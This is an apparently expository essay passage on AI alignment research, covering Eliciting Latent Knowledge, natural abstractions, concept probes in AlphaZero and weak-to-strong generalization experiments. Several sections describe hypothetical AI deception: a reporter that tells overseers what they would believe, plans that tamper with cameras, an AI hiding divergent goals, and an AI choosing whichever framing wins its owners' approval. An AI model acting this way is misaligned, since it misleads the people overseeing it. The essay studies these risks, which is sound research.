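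Some goals turn out to refer to things that don't exist. Conitzer's remark about people who care what happens to ghosts goes back to John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020), which treats human values as depending on latent variables, things that a mind infers instead of sensing directly. Trees are latent variables, and so is another person's happiness. People care about these things themselves and not only about their own estimates of them, so someone who wants a stranger to be happy does not just want the stranger to look happy. But an AI trying to help someone who wants ghosts to be happy is stuck. If it uses that person's model of the world, which includes ghosts, it will make bad predictions, while a better model contains nothing for the wish to refer to.

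This problem is less severe for most human concepts. As Wentworth points out, even an alien with a very different picture of the world could notice that trees form a repeating pattern, and that examining one tree tells you something about others. His "pointers problem" is to work out what in the world, if anything, each human concept points to. In 2020 he considered it the main conceptual barrier to alignment.

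People cope when something they care about turns out not to exist. A widow who tends a grave so that her husband's spirit will be at peace may stop believing in spirits. She might give up the visits, continue them in his memory, or spend the time with his sister. Her old wish does not determine which of these she should do, and another widow might reasonably choose differently. An AI that served her would need to know how she revises her goals as well as what they were, and she might not know that herself until she stopped believing.

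### The vault

De Blanc's agent could compare its two models because someone had written both down. Nobody has written down the world model of a trained network or of a human. Paul Christiano calls it "world-model mismatch" when an AI and a human both predict what they will see but describe the causes differently. For example, an AI might classify plants without a category for "tree". To say how many trees are in a garden, it would first have to translate from its own model into the human one.

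In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) turn this into a specific training problem. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the AI, the predictor, is a network that takes the camera's view and a proposed series of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Many of these plans are too complicated for anyone to follow, and some might look good only because they swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera.

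The predictor could hardly forecast the video from a rigged camera unless it represented the rigging internally. That representation is the latent knowledge in the title. To get an honest answer about whether the diamond is still in the room, people attach a second part to the network, the reporter, which can use the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions. They train the reporter on simple scenes where they are sure what happened, and hope that it will also answer honestly about scenes they cannot judge.

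Two different reporters would pass this training. One, the direct translator, converts what the predictor has worked out into human terms. The predictor might record what is at every point in space, while people think of the diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country. The translator finds the diamond's position and reports which of these descriptions fits. The other, the human simulator, works out what a person watching the predicted video would believe.

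In the training scenes, people are right about what happened, so both reporters give the same answers and earn the same score. If people sometimes mislabel a scene, the simulator scores higher because it repeats their mistakes. If a thief takes the diamond and fools the camera so well that no viewer could tell, the translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the simulator answers that it is safe. If the network had learned the simulator, the AI's search would favour plans that fool people, since those plans get good reports. Experiments can partly settle which reporter a real network would learn, and some researchers study this by training strong models on labels from weak ones.

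### Why a wider gap could favour the simulator

One might expect training to find the translator because it seems simpler than the simulator. The simulator has to contain a model of how people see the world and draw conclusions, whereas the translator only has to locate the answer inside the predictor. A developer could try to favour the translator by penalising complicated reporters during training.

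Christiano and colleagues explain why that might fail. The difficulty of simulating a person depends on the human model of the world, which stays the same however the AI thinks. The difficulty of translating depends on how the AI represents each thing people ask about, so translation can keep getting harder as the AI's model becomes larger and less like the human one.

As an invented example, suppose the simulator has a complexity of 50 units whatever concepts the AI uses, and the translator has 5 units for every AI concept that humans lack. With four such concepts, the translator's complexity is 20, so a preference for simplicity clearly favors it. With ten, the two are equally complex. With thirty, the translator's complexity is 150, and the same preference favors the simulator. The training method, the questions and the supervisors' skill are the same in each case, so honest reporting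 becomes harder to obtain only because the AI's concepts are further from human ones.

This is a direct argument for the claim that alignment gets harder as the conceptual gap widens, but it depends on several assumptions. The complexity of translating the AI's concepts into human ones might not rise linearly, or might level off. Christiano and colleagues say only that it has no obvious upper limit. Their example is a predictor that models the world in terms of molecules, then atoms, then fields, while people want to know how many people are in a room. They grant that this isn't very realistic and could not continue forever, because the physical world is only finitely complex. If the natural abstraction hypothesis is right, and capable minds mostly arrive at the same concepts, the complexity would rise slowly and the simulator might never become simpler than the translator. The argument also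 requires training to prefer simplicity in roughly the sense used here.

The conceptual gap means the translator needs a lot of computation, whereas the simulator does harm only when people misjudge what they are seeing. That can happen because the AI plans better than they do or has information they lack. A reporter that copied human judgement would give true answers if people could check every result perfectly, even if the AI's concepts were very strange. If an AI shared every human concept but was much better at tampering with cameras, the translator would need little computation, though training might still not find it.

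### Remedies and counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues test remedies with a game. A "builder" proposes a way of training the reporter, and a "breaker" tries to describe a possible case in which that training would produce a bad reporter. A single such case, even an unlikely one, defeats the proposal. They set the standard this high because they fear a method that works on human-level AI could fail soon afterwards, leaving too little time to find another.

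Several proposals look for training examples that the simulator would get wrong. For instance, a trusted person could operate the vault herself, try to fool the people watching, and then label the scene. If the camera had a hundred software flaws and she exploited one that a viewer hadn't considered, the viewer would miss the trick, and a reporter that copied the viewer would lose points. But training might produce a reporter that copied an extremely thorough viewer who checked for all hundred flaws. That reporter would label the scene correctly but would still miss an attack based on physics that no human knows.

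People might then learn the missing physics from AI assistants. The counterexample is that explanation may cost too much. Training a network to predict how proteins fold may cost much less than training one that can also explain why a particular protein folds as it does. If explanation generally costs more, a developer with a limited budget could build a predictor but not assistants able to explain everything it has learned. People could instead skip the explanations and adopt whatever model of the world makes the best predictions. But that model might have no entry for "diamond" or "robber", in which case the supervisors would face the same crisis as de Blanc's agent and could not say whether the diamond was safe.

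Other proposals keep the same training examples but penalise some feature of how the reporter reaches its answers. One penalises long calculations. This should favour the translator, which can reuse work the predictor has already done, over the simulator, which has to work out what a person would believe. Christiano and colleagues think this is more promising than most of the ideas they considered. It could fail if the training questions require only fairly easy human reasoning and the predictor is so large that even looking up an answer takes a long time.

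A related idea penalises reporters that wait for the finished video. The translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed that the diamond is gone, but the simulator seems to need a prediction of what people will see. The breaker replies with a robber who rigs the camera first and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once he has rigged the camera, it is certain that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet that he will take it. A reporter penalised for waiting could therefore answer sooner by reporting what people will believe.

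The Alignment Research Center, which published the report, then offered prizes for better ideas. Its *ELK prize results* reports that it received 197 proposals and awarded 32 of them prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. Including smaller awards for honourable mentions, it paid out $274,000. A proposal could win by overcoming every counterexample then known, and the Center later published new counterexamples to the winning ideas.

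One winner, Sam Marks, suggested penalising reporters whose answers change abruptly between nearly identical situations. For example, a robber might put a screen in front of the camera showing a film of the diamond in its place. He takes one second to raise it on the first attempt, half a second on the next, then a quarter, until the screen goes up between two frames and no viewer can see it happen. The last theft a viewer could detect and the first one they could not are almost identical, but the simulator's answer switches from "gone" to "safe", while the translator's answer barely changes. However, it is hard to measure how similar two situations are inside the predictor. If the predictor represents the world in something like sentences, a tiny change to the record, such as adding the word "not", can describe a very different world, so the translator's answers would jump too.

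Many entrants proposed rewarding the reporter when its answers help a second AI with some task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state. True answers should carry more useful information than a human's guesses. But the reporter could also make up answers to questions that nobody can check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon, and use them as a code that the second AI could read. The Alignment Research Center thinks developers could block this trick by avoiding irrelevant questions, but it expects subtler versions to remain, because whenever tampering is possible, the video leaves many facts undetermined.

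The counterexamples show that none of these methods is guaranteed to work. But a real AI might not learn to simulate its supervisors, since many of the counterexamples need a predictor with some special structure, and a developer could combine several remedies. Christiano and colleagues say that even just training on easy questions might work. In 2021 Christiano put the chance that a solution exists for the worst case at perhaps 50 per cent.

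Christiano and colleagues also require a solution to give honest answers only to plain questions about ordinary things. Suppose an AI built tiny machines that people had no concept for. People might not need the concept, because the machines would threaten them only by doing something they do understand, such as injuring someone or quietly changing how people make decisions. A reporter that answered honestly about injuries and decisions could keep people safe while they learned about the machines. If this is right, people need translations of their own concepts but can manage for a long time without translations of the AI's. This doesn't help with the doped diamonds, where nobody is in danger and the disagreement is about whether a borderline thing counts as a diamond. Christiano and colleagues deliberately leave such disagreements out.

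### Recent results

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) state the problem mathematically. They represent the AI's situation as a diagram of causes and effects that also marks its decisions and rewards. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if the AI considers it the most probable answer given what it has observed. For a sufficiently capable and well-informed AI, the truthful answer and the honest answer are the same, so rewarding correct answers is a sensible way to encourage honesty where people can check them.

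The problem arises when humans cannot check the AI's answers. Suppose an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or faulty, and an AI learns to predict the labels. Later it evaluates code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to find. It may have learned to say whether code is correct, or to say what the engineer would say. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the engineer's mistakes during training follow a pattern the AI can learn, then any AI that performs optimally under all conditions will imitate the engineer. They also prove that if the engineer makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, then a training method that does not favor any one of several equally capable AIs may produce one that imitates the engineer.

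The second result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It shows that methods that judge an AI only by its behaviour cannot provide certainty, but it does not estimate how often they would fail. A method that also examined the network's internals could avoid this limit. Friedl and colleagues recommend research in that direction but offer no solution.

Friedl and colleagues also assume that the AI and its developers describe the world with the same variables, so the engineer and the AI both know what a bug is. Training therefore risks producing an imitator even without a conceptual gap, as long as the AI knows things that its supervisors do not. A conceptual gap could increase that risk by making the honest AI more complicated than the imitator. It could also make honesty hard to define. Friedl and colleagues ask what an honest answer would be to a question about a variable with no counterpart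 in the AI's model of the world. An AI would face this problem if it were asked whether the ghosts are happy.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes a practical approach in which developers train a model on a range of checking standards and tell it which one applies. In deployment, they ask for the answer that an ideal evaluator would accept, hoping the model has learned what better checking means and can go beyond the best checking it has seen. This might well help with ordinary carelessness. But the model could learn from the difference between hurried and careful reviewers to imagine an even more careful human, like the thorough viewer who checks for all hundred flaws and misses the unknown physics.

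In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove a theorem about when a translation between two sets of concepts exists, which the work above does not settle. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about the same observations but explain them with different hidden variables. Alice wants a guarantee that anyone who knew the values of Bob's variables could work out the value of hers, whatever variables Bob uses.

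Alice has that guarantee exactly when her variable meets two conditions, which Wentworth and Lorell call mediation and redundancy. Temperature meets both when several well-separated portions of gas have settled to the same temperature. It satisfies mediation because once Alice knows it, she can learn nothing more about the other portions from the details of one. It satisfies redundancy because she can work it out from any one portion alone. Bob's variables, whatever they are, must account for everything the portions have in common. That includes the temperature, since it can be worked out from every portion, so Bob's variables must contain it.

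The second condition is necessary because Bob might crudely use the complete details of one portion as his hidden variable, since they also account for whatever that portion shares with the rest. He then could not recover Alice's concept unless it were recoverable from a single portion. Wentworth and Lorell show that the theorem holds approximately when its conditions hold approximately, which matters because few everyday concepts would meet them exactly.

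If Alice is a human and Bob an AI, the theorem describes which human concepts are sure to carry over to the AI's model. "Diamond" seems a fairly good candidate, since almost any part of a stone identifies it. The happiness of ghosts does not qualify, because no observation reveals it. The happiness of a stranger is a more worrying case, because what looks like a smile can be a grimace, and a single glimpse of someone's life may reveal little about how it is going overall. An AI might still have a concept of happiness that matches the human one, but this theorem would not guarantee it.

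The guarantee also covers only observations about which the two agents make the same predictions, and a much more capable AI would presumably predict many things differently. It doesn't include a method for carrying out the translation either. In the vault example, we assume a translation exists, and the difficulty is getting a network to learn it when imitating people earns the same score. Wentworth and Lorell point out that some probability distributions contain no variable that meets both conditions. Researchers have to measure whether the concepts that matter most to people come close to meeting them, and whether real networks have learned those concepts.

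## Measurements inside networks: how far AI concepts match human ones

John Wentworth thinks the natural abstraction hypothesis, that capable minds mostly arrive at the same concepts, is probably true. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), he suggests that differing views on this hypothesis account for most of his disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky about how dangerous AI is. He compares their beliefs to two copies of a computer program that differ in a single number, which can change many of the outputs. When Wentworth assumes the hypothesis is false, he ends up with roughly Yudkowsky's views, and a 99 per cent probability of doom seems reasonable to him.

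Wentworth starts from an extreme case in which an AI has no faithful version of human concepts at all, perhaps because the translation would be too long to fit inside the system. Nobody could then give the AI human values or get it to follow instructions reliably, because the words would have no exact counterpart in its thinking. An AI that wanted to keep humans around would be applying its own notion of "human", and might replace people with something that took fewer resources and also fitted that notion. Researchers who looked inside it would find only rough correlations that failed in new situations. The AI would also know that its goals would diverge from human ones, which would give it a reason to hide them. Wentworth allows one possible exception, corrigibility, which means that an AI lets people correct it or switch it off. That idea might be simple enough for even a very alien mind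 to have.

Wentworth calls this story oversimplified. If the hypothesis is false, he expects translations to exist but to be long, so developers would need great precision to get one into an AI. If it is true, most human concepts have reasonably short translations, and the usual approaches to alignment might work. He puts the chance that Yudkowsky is basically right on this point at about 10 to 20 per cent.

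Yudkowsky once wrote that AI is "utterly alien on a staggering scale", but his reply to Wentworth's post is milder. He would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI. He expects a worse match for concepts about what one can do with things, and the worst match for concepts that depend partly on the mind using them. "Easy to understand" is an example, because how easy a textbook is depends on the reader. An AI that never makes an effort might lack this category and instead sort problems by the methods that work on them, although Yudkowsky allows that some mapping might still exist.

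He places corrigibility and human values in this last group. If he is right, an AI could share all of people's physics concepts and still have no concept that closely matches what they care about. It isn't obvious which concepts belong in the group, though. One participant in the discussion listed marriage among the concepts that do not depend on the mind using them. Another, Martin Randall, replied that after a Catholic annulment a priest might say two people had never been married, while Randall would say they had.

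Yudkowsky also doubts that current training methods can reliably aim an AI at any goal its builders choose, even if a short translation of the goal exists. Wentworth shares this doubt, so neither thinks matching concepts would be enough to make an AI safe.

### Human concepts in AlphaZero

Language models are a poor test of the hypothesis because they learn from human writing and could have copied their concepts from it. AlphaZero, a program built by the AI company DeepMind, is a better test because it learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. It became much stronger than any human player.

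In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked for human chess concepts inside AlphaZero's network. They used probes, which are simple formulas that try to predict something, such as whether the player still has both bishops, from the activity in one layer of a network. If a probe gives correct answers for positions it was not fitted to, that layer contains the information in an easily readable form. Some of the concepts came from Stockfish, a conventional chess program whose programmers built in human chess knowledge, and the researchers coded 116 more themselves. As a check, they ran the probes on the raw board and on an untrained network, where many of the concepts were hard to read.

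In the trained network, probes could predict many of the concepts with high but imperfect accuracy. McGrath and colleagues also tried to use the number of each type of piece on each side to predict AlphaZero's estimate of who would win. The weights in the best formula show how much each type of piece counts compared with a pawn. After 128,000 of the million training steps, these weights were close to the values that beginners learn, although nothing in the training rewarded AlphaZero for thinking like a person.

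The match worsened for some concepts as AlphaZero improved. Stockfish's score for threats became easier to read from AlphaZero's network during training and then harder again. Its score for material, the total value of the pieces, also became harder to read from the later layers. AlphaZero may have been moving away from human concepts, or it may have grasped the same concepts better than Stockfish's scores, which are programmers' approximations.

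Some of the probes' errors support that second explanation. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where a probe's prediction of Stockfish's overall score was most wrong. In all twelve where the prediction was too favourable to White, Black's queen could be recaptured in an exchange. Stockfish's formula can leave this out because another part of the program searches future moves. AlphaZero's network had apparently accounted for the coming capture, which any chess player would find sensible.

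The later layers are harder to interpret. For many concepts, the probes' accuracy stopped improving about halfway through the network. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the remaining layers either choose the move or compute something that was not on their list of concepts. They also used a method that finds recurring patterns of activity without human labels, but could not explain most of those it found in the later layers.

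Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, report a similar decline in a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy in the early layers but only 50 to 65 per cent in the deeper ones, which they describe as drifting towards alien representations. That description may be too strong, because the network may use a concept and then drop it before choosing a move. A failed probe shows that a human concept is hard to read at that point, but it doesn't show what the network represents instead.

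### New concepts for four grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. Their paper, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, is the study mentioned earlier in which grandmasters learned from the program.

Before it moves, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations and chooses the one it rates best. Schut and colleagues compared the network's activity along the chosen line with its activity along lines it had rejected. They looked for a list of numbers, v, that scored the chosen line higher throughout:

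v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here z⁺ₜ is the network's activity at step t of the chosen line, and z⁻ₜ is its activity at the same step of a rejected line. Multiplying the matching entries of v and z and adding up the results gives the score. If a plan worked by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece, they reversed the inequality. They also preferred a v with few non-zero entries, so that it would capture a single idea. Each v was a candidate concept, and positions that satisfied the same inequalities served as examples of it.

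To find advanced concepts, the researchers searched only positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. They then applied two filters to the candidate concepts. One kept only concepts that they could teach to an earlier version of AlphaZero, which agreed with the final version on fewer than a fifth of a concept's example positions. They trained the earlier version on some of the examples and tested it on others. In the results they show, it improved faster than it did after training on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

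The other filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues recorded the network's activity on positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from AlphaZero's games than from the grandmasters' games. This is a reasonable way to find ideas missing from human play, though a grandmaster may know an idea that rarely comes up in games.

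The teachability stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates, and the novelty test removed 27.1 per cent of the rest. Out of every thousand candidates, 24 passed the first stage and 17 or 18 passed both.

Four grandmasters, who all hold or have held world championship titles, then tried to learn some of the concepts. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, and next studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's preferred moves, without explanations or names for the concepts. Finally, they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

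| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The last entry may contain a misprint, since the preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) gives 44 per cent, which fits 7 of 16 better. Together, the grandmasters went from solving a quarter of the puzzles to solving just under half. They improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, did equally well on three and worse on two.

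Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept. The study had only four participants, and some puzzles may have been harder than others. Seeing AlphaZero's moves may also have led the grandmasters to look for stranger moves in general, without teaching them any particular concept. The study had no comparison group that studied other surprising positions, which would have helped to distinguish this effect from learning a concept.

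The selection also makes the result look more hopeful than it is. The study kept only concepts that could be taught to another AI, then found that people could learn most of them, so the share of all AlphaZero's concepts that people could learn remains unknown. The 97.6 per cent that were removed were not necessarily unteachable, since the paper's wording suggests that many may have dropped out because no suitable AI pupil existed for them. The study is still evidence against the view that people cannot learn anything a superhuman system discovers.

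One of the puzzles illustrates what the grandmasters were learning. The grandmaster wanted to put a bishop on a good, natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, where it tempted Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This seemingly pointless detour matters because the pawn's advance weakens the shelter around Black's king, so White can later give up the queen and come out ahead. Without that pawn move, the same sacrifice would lose.

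People can follow every step of this plan once they see it. They already knew about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing pieces, but AlphaZero combined these ideas in a way one grandmaster called "not natural". So far, this looks more like a gap in capability than in concepts. But Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't clear what this puzzle has in common with others that fall under the same AlphaZero concept. The grandmaster who studied that concept improved from zero to two correct puzzles out of four, possibly without being able to say what the concept was.

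### Whether networks agree with one another

If capable minds converge on the same concepts, separately trained networks should resemble one another too. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a strong version of this idea, the Platonic representation hypothesis. They argued that networks trained on different data, even different kinds such as pictures and text, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Part of their evidence was that larger vision and language models tend to match more closely in which things they represent as similar. For example, a vision model might represent photographs of lemons and limes similarly, and a language model might do the same with their captions.

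This is weaker evidence about human concepts than it might seem. People took the photographs and wrote the captions, so the models may resemble each other partly because they learned from data made by humans. Two systems can also agree about which things are similar while using different concepts. A wine merchant and a chemist might agree on which wines are alike, although the merchant is thinking about fruit and the chemist about acids.

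AlphaZero provides a small test without human data. McGrath and colleagues trained it several times from different random starting points. The runs arrived at similar values for the pieces but disagreed about the Ruy Lopez, a popular opening in which Black has two main replies that many experts consider equally good. Two runs gave one reply a probability of about 90 per cent, and two others gave the alternative nearly as much.

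The natural abstraction hypothesis is consistent with both results. Any good player has to learn that a queen is worth more than a pawn, but neither of those two replies is much better than the other, so chance can decide which one a network prefers. For alignment, it matters whether human values are more like the worth of a queen or more like a preference among openings. These studies can't settle that, because their concepts describe pieces on a board and not the experience of the player, which is the kind of concept where Yudkowsky expects the largest mismatch.

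### Detecting a missing concept

People may be able to notice that they lack a concept even when they can't say what it is. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who believes the Earth is flat and navigates by two measurements, their distances to the North Pole and the South Pole. They expect one to rise whenever the other falls. Then a traveller dives into the ocean and gets closer to both poles at once. The flat-earther has no concept of depth on a round planet, but can see that the two distances no longer change as expected.

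Parisini and colleagues call this frustration. Two known concepts are frustrated when their relationships with a third factor imply one sign for their relationship with each other, but that relationship has the opposite sign. If a hidden factor lowers both distances, for example, they should rise and fall together, but the flat-earther sees them move in opposite directions.

To look for frustration in real data, Parisini and colleagues compared models that must reach their answers through human-named concepts with sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into features without being given any concepts in advance. They counted only differences that affect the task, because a simpler geometric comparison failed to detect frustration.

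One test used 28,000 news headlines, some of them sarcastic. Positive and negative sentiment usually oppose each other in headlines, but a headline with strong emotion tends to score higher on both. The measured frustration between the two was higher when the first kind of model had only those concepts, and it fell when the researchers added emotional intensity as a third named concept. Frustration also fell in a test with photographs of gulls and terns when they added wing pattern as a concept.

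The evidence is weak. In both tests the p-value was 0.0488, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, and it came from ten overlapping splits of the same data. The "missing" concepts were ordinary human ones that the researchers had deliberately left out, so the tests suggest that an omitted concept can leave a trace but do not show that a network has concepts nobody could name. The networks tested were also far less capable than today's best systems.

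Their simulations are more worrying for anyone who hopes to make an AI reason only in human terms. The restricted model was less accurate when a hidden concept conflicted with the named ones than when it reinforced them, while an unrestricted model did about equally well in both cases. The conflict also made the restricted model worse at estimating the named concepts themselves. An AI confined to familiar concepts might therefore not only lose some of its ability, as the ants in Conitzer's stories did, but also stop using the familiar words quite as people do.

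### Whether the AI could do the translating

A natural reply is that a smarter AI could learn human concepts and translate its own thoughts into them, even if people could never learn the AI's concepts.

There is a good argument that an AI would have to learn human concepts. An AI that deals with people needs to predict their behaviour, which depends on what they believe and want. Lucius Bushnaq, in a comment on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, compares this to predicting students' mistakes on a maths problem, which is easier for someone who knows the right answer. People often struggle to say what they would value if they thought harder, and an AI could better predict their next attempt if it had worked out what they were trying to say. Human concepts also fit inside a human brain, so a much larger system should have room for a model of them. This makes Wentworth's extreme case,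 where the translation doesn't fit, hard to believe.

People who expect AIs to have alien concepts can reply that prediction doesn't require an AI to *think* in human terms. They imagine an AI that models the whole world as quantum fields. Nobody could build one, but in principle it could predict a person's words by calculating what every particle in the person's body will do. It would answer questions about promises correctly without needing the category "promise".

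Suppose a company's owners tell this AI to run the company in ways they would accept. While they review its decisions, the AI can aim for their actual approval, a physical event that it predicts very well. When it later makes decisions that nobody reviews, "what the owners would accept" refers to something that never happens. The meaning of the phrase then depends on how the AI has extended it from its training, using concepts in which an owner is not a basic kind of thing.

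The AI could still simulate the owners and ask them. But it would have to decide how much to tell them, how long to let them think, and whether it may try to persuade them. An owner might accept a plan after hearing that it will double profits, but refuse it after hearing how many people will lose their jobs. If the AI chose whichever description won approval, it would do things the owners would hate, even though it understood them extremely well.

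The asymmetry reply therefore refutes the claim that an alien AI could not know what people mean, but it does not show that the AI would care. It also does not help people check what the AI tells them, since they would be relying on the AI's own account of its thoughts. Before they could trust that account, training would have to produce the direct translator rather than a system that says whatever people would believe.

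### Having a concept and acting on it

An AI may have a human concept without using it to decide what to do. It may also have concepts that people lack, and these could affect its goals, its methods, both or neither. Evidence about what a network contains is therefore not enough to establish what the AI is trying to achieve.

AlphaZero's early layers contain information that its estimate of who will win apparently does not use directly. The chess engine Stockfish has a score called imbalance, which adjusts for the particular mix of pieces on each side. McGrath and colleagues could read this score from AlphaZero's early layers, but not from the last layer of the main part of the network. When they tried to predict AlphaZero's estimate, imbalance had almost no weight, while material had a large one. These findings are correlations, so they cannot prove what caused the estimate.

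A hospital AI might contain a readable estimate of each patient's pain but assign beds only by how soon each patient is likely to leave. A researcher who found the estimate might wrongly conclude that the AI was trying to relieve pain. A better test would be to change the estimate inside the network and see whether the AI gave beds to different patients.

In a good case, an AI would pursue a goal that people understand by methods they don't, as a doctor treating ants might use an antifungal. In a bad case, it would have an excellent model of human welfare but aim at something else. The AlphaZero studies can't show which case applies to other systems, because they measure how AlphaZero represents the board, and its designers fixed its goal in advance as winning at chess, which people already understand.

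### Concepts before values

Rane, Bruna and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, argue that people need to align an AI's concepts with their own before they can try to align its values. In their example, an adult sharing juice with a young child pours the same amount into a short, wide glass and a tall, thin one. Even after watching, the child believes that the tall glass holds more, because young children do not yet have the concept of volume. Both may want equal shares and still quarrel about whether the division is fair.

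Some of their examples involve AI systems, such as an image classifier that had learned to apply the label "wolf" to the snow in the background of wolf photographs. These failures are real, but they are the opposite of the fear about superhuman AI, which is that it will have concepts humans lack. The classifier lacked a concept that any child has, and better training might well have given it that concept. AlphaZero already has many human concepts and seems to have others as well.

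Rane and colleagues think that a shared language does not prove that two minds share concepts. They cite the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who imagined a linguist hearing a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" and point towards a rabbit. The word might mean "rabbit", a part of a rabbit, or a brief stage in a rabbit's life, and no amount of pointing would show which. The researchers say that comparing the internal workings of two minds helps but cannot guarantee that an AI uses a concept as a person would. They recommend connecting an AI's words to sights and other experience, and letting people and AI systems correct misunderstandings as they talk, as people do with one another.

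This would probably catch many ordinary mismatches, though it would be less use against a system like the human simulator.

People do not always need to share a concept before they can agree on a result. For example, an adult can pour juice into two identical glasses, and a child will see that the levels match and be satisfied without learning anything about volume. People could often agree with an AI on a result they would recognise, but recognising it becomes harder as the AI takes on work that its supervisors could not do themselves.

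## Controlled experiments: weaker supervisors and stronger systems

An AI trained on flawed labels may learn the task or its supervisors' mistakes. When the supervisors are the best human experts, researchers struggle to measure which happens, because nobody else has reliable answers to check against. They therefore run experiments with a weak AI model in place of the humans and a stronger model in place of a future AI. Since the researchers know the right answers, they can score both models.

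Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) set out this design at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They trained a small model on correct answers to some questions, then had it answer a second batch, where it made mistakes. They trained a large model on those flawed answers. They trained another copy of the large model on correct answers to measure how well it could do with a perfect supervisor.

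The large model could outperform its supervisor because it had already been trained on a vast amount of text and might have learned the subject. The labels then only had to show it which task to do. Suppose a beginner in French marks a hundred sentences as right or wrong and misjudges twenty. A native speaker who looked through the marks would soon see what the beginner was trying to do, and could do it better. But if the beginner always misjudged the subjunctive, the native speaker might copy that mistake, as the human simulator would.

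### How much of the gap the student closes

Burns and colleagues score the result as the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

"Weak" is the supervisor's score, "weak-to-strong" is the score of the student trained on the supervisor's labels, and "strong ceiling" is the score of the copy trained on correct answers. If these are 60, 72 and 80 per cent, the student gained 12 points out of a possible 20, so the PGR is 12/20, or 0.6. A PGR of 1 means the flawed labels worked as well as correct ones. A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its supervisor, and a negative PGR means it did worse.

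Students with the same PGR can make different numbers of mistakes. With a supervisor at 75 per cent and the same ceiling, a student at 78 would also have a PGR of 0.6, but it would be wrong 22 per cent of the time instead of 28. The PGR also doesn't show which mistakes remain, so a student that fixed its supervisor's careless slips but kept the dangerous errors could still score well.

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computing power to train as the smallest. On language tasks, including questions about ethics and common sense, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its supervisor was only as good as the much older GPT-2. They raised this to nearly 80 per cent by also rewarding GPT-4 for being confident in its own answers, even where its supervisor's labels disagreed. On chess puzzles, the best approach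 was to use models of intermediate size, each supervising the next.

The students did much worse at reward modelling, or predicting which of a chatbot's answers people will prefer. This is the most worrying result, because developers use such predictions to train their models. No remedy worked on every kind of task. Burns and colleagues found the results encouraging overall, but concluded that training on human feedback will probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

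### Wider and narrower gaps

If alignment gets harder as the gap between supervisor and student widens, a student should recover less from a weaker supervisor. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) trained the same 14-billion-parameter student under two supervisors, GPT-2 and a more capable model with 1.8 billion parameters. The student's ceiling was about 90 per cent or a little higher on each task.

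| Task | Supervisor | Supervisor's accuracy | Student's accuracy | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | GPT-2 | 64.7% | 77.9% | 0.46 |
| Science questions | 1.8B model | 83.8% | 88.1% | 0.45 |
| Yes-or-no reading questions | GPT-2 | 64.9% | 65.9% | 0.04 |
| Yes-or-no reading questions | 1.8B model | 78.9% | 80.9% | 0.18 |
| Common-sense reading questions | GPT-2 | 67.2% | 72.0% | 0.21 |
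| Common-sense reading questions | 1.8B model | 79.1% | 81.4% | 0.21 |

The student was always more accurate with the better supervisor, but on two of the tasks it recovered almost the same share of the gap with either one. That share depended more on the task than on the supervisor. The student recovered nearly half the gap on science questions even with the weaker supervisor, but less than a fifth on the yes-or-no questions with the better one.

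The confidence method was unreliable when the student was much stronger than its supervisor. On the yes-or-no questions, a student that used it under GPT-2 scored 62.2 per cent, worse than GPT-2 itself. Apparently, training a student to favour its own answers over its supervisor's can reinforce its errors. Under the better supervisor, the same method recovered about a third of the performance gap.

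Lang and colleagues suggest having the student first estimate whether it knows the answer. It then learns from its own answer where it expects to be right, and from an adjusted version of the supervisor's label elsewhere. This method beat the others on all three tasks, and on each task it recovered more of the gap when the supervisor was closer to the student in ability. But the researchers taught the student to judge its own knowledge using separate questions whose correct answers were known. People supervising a superhuman AI would have such questions only for easier material, and would have to hope that the AI's ability to judge what it knows carried over to harder questions.

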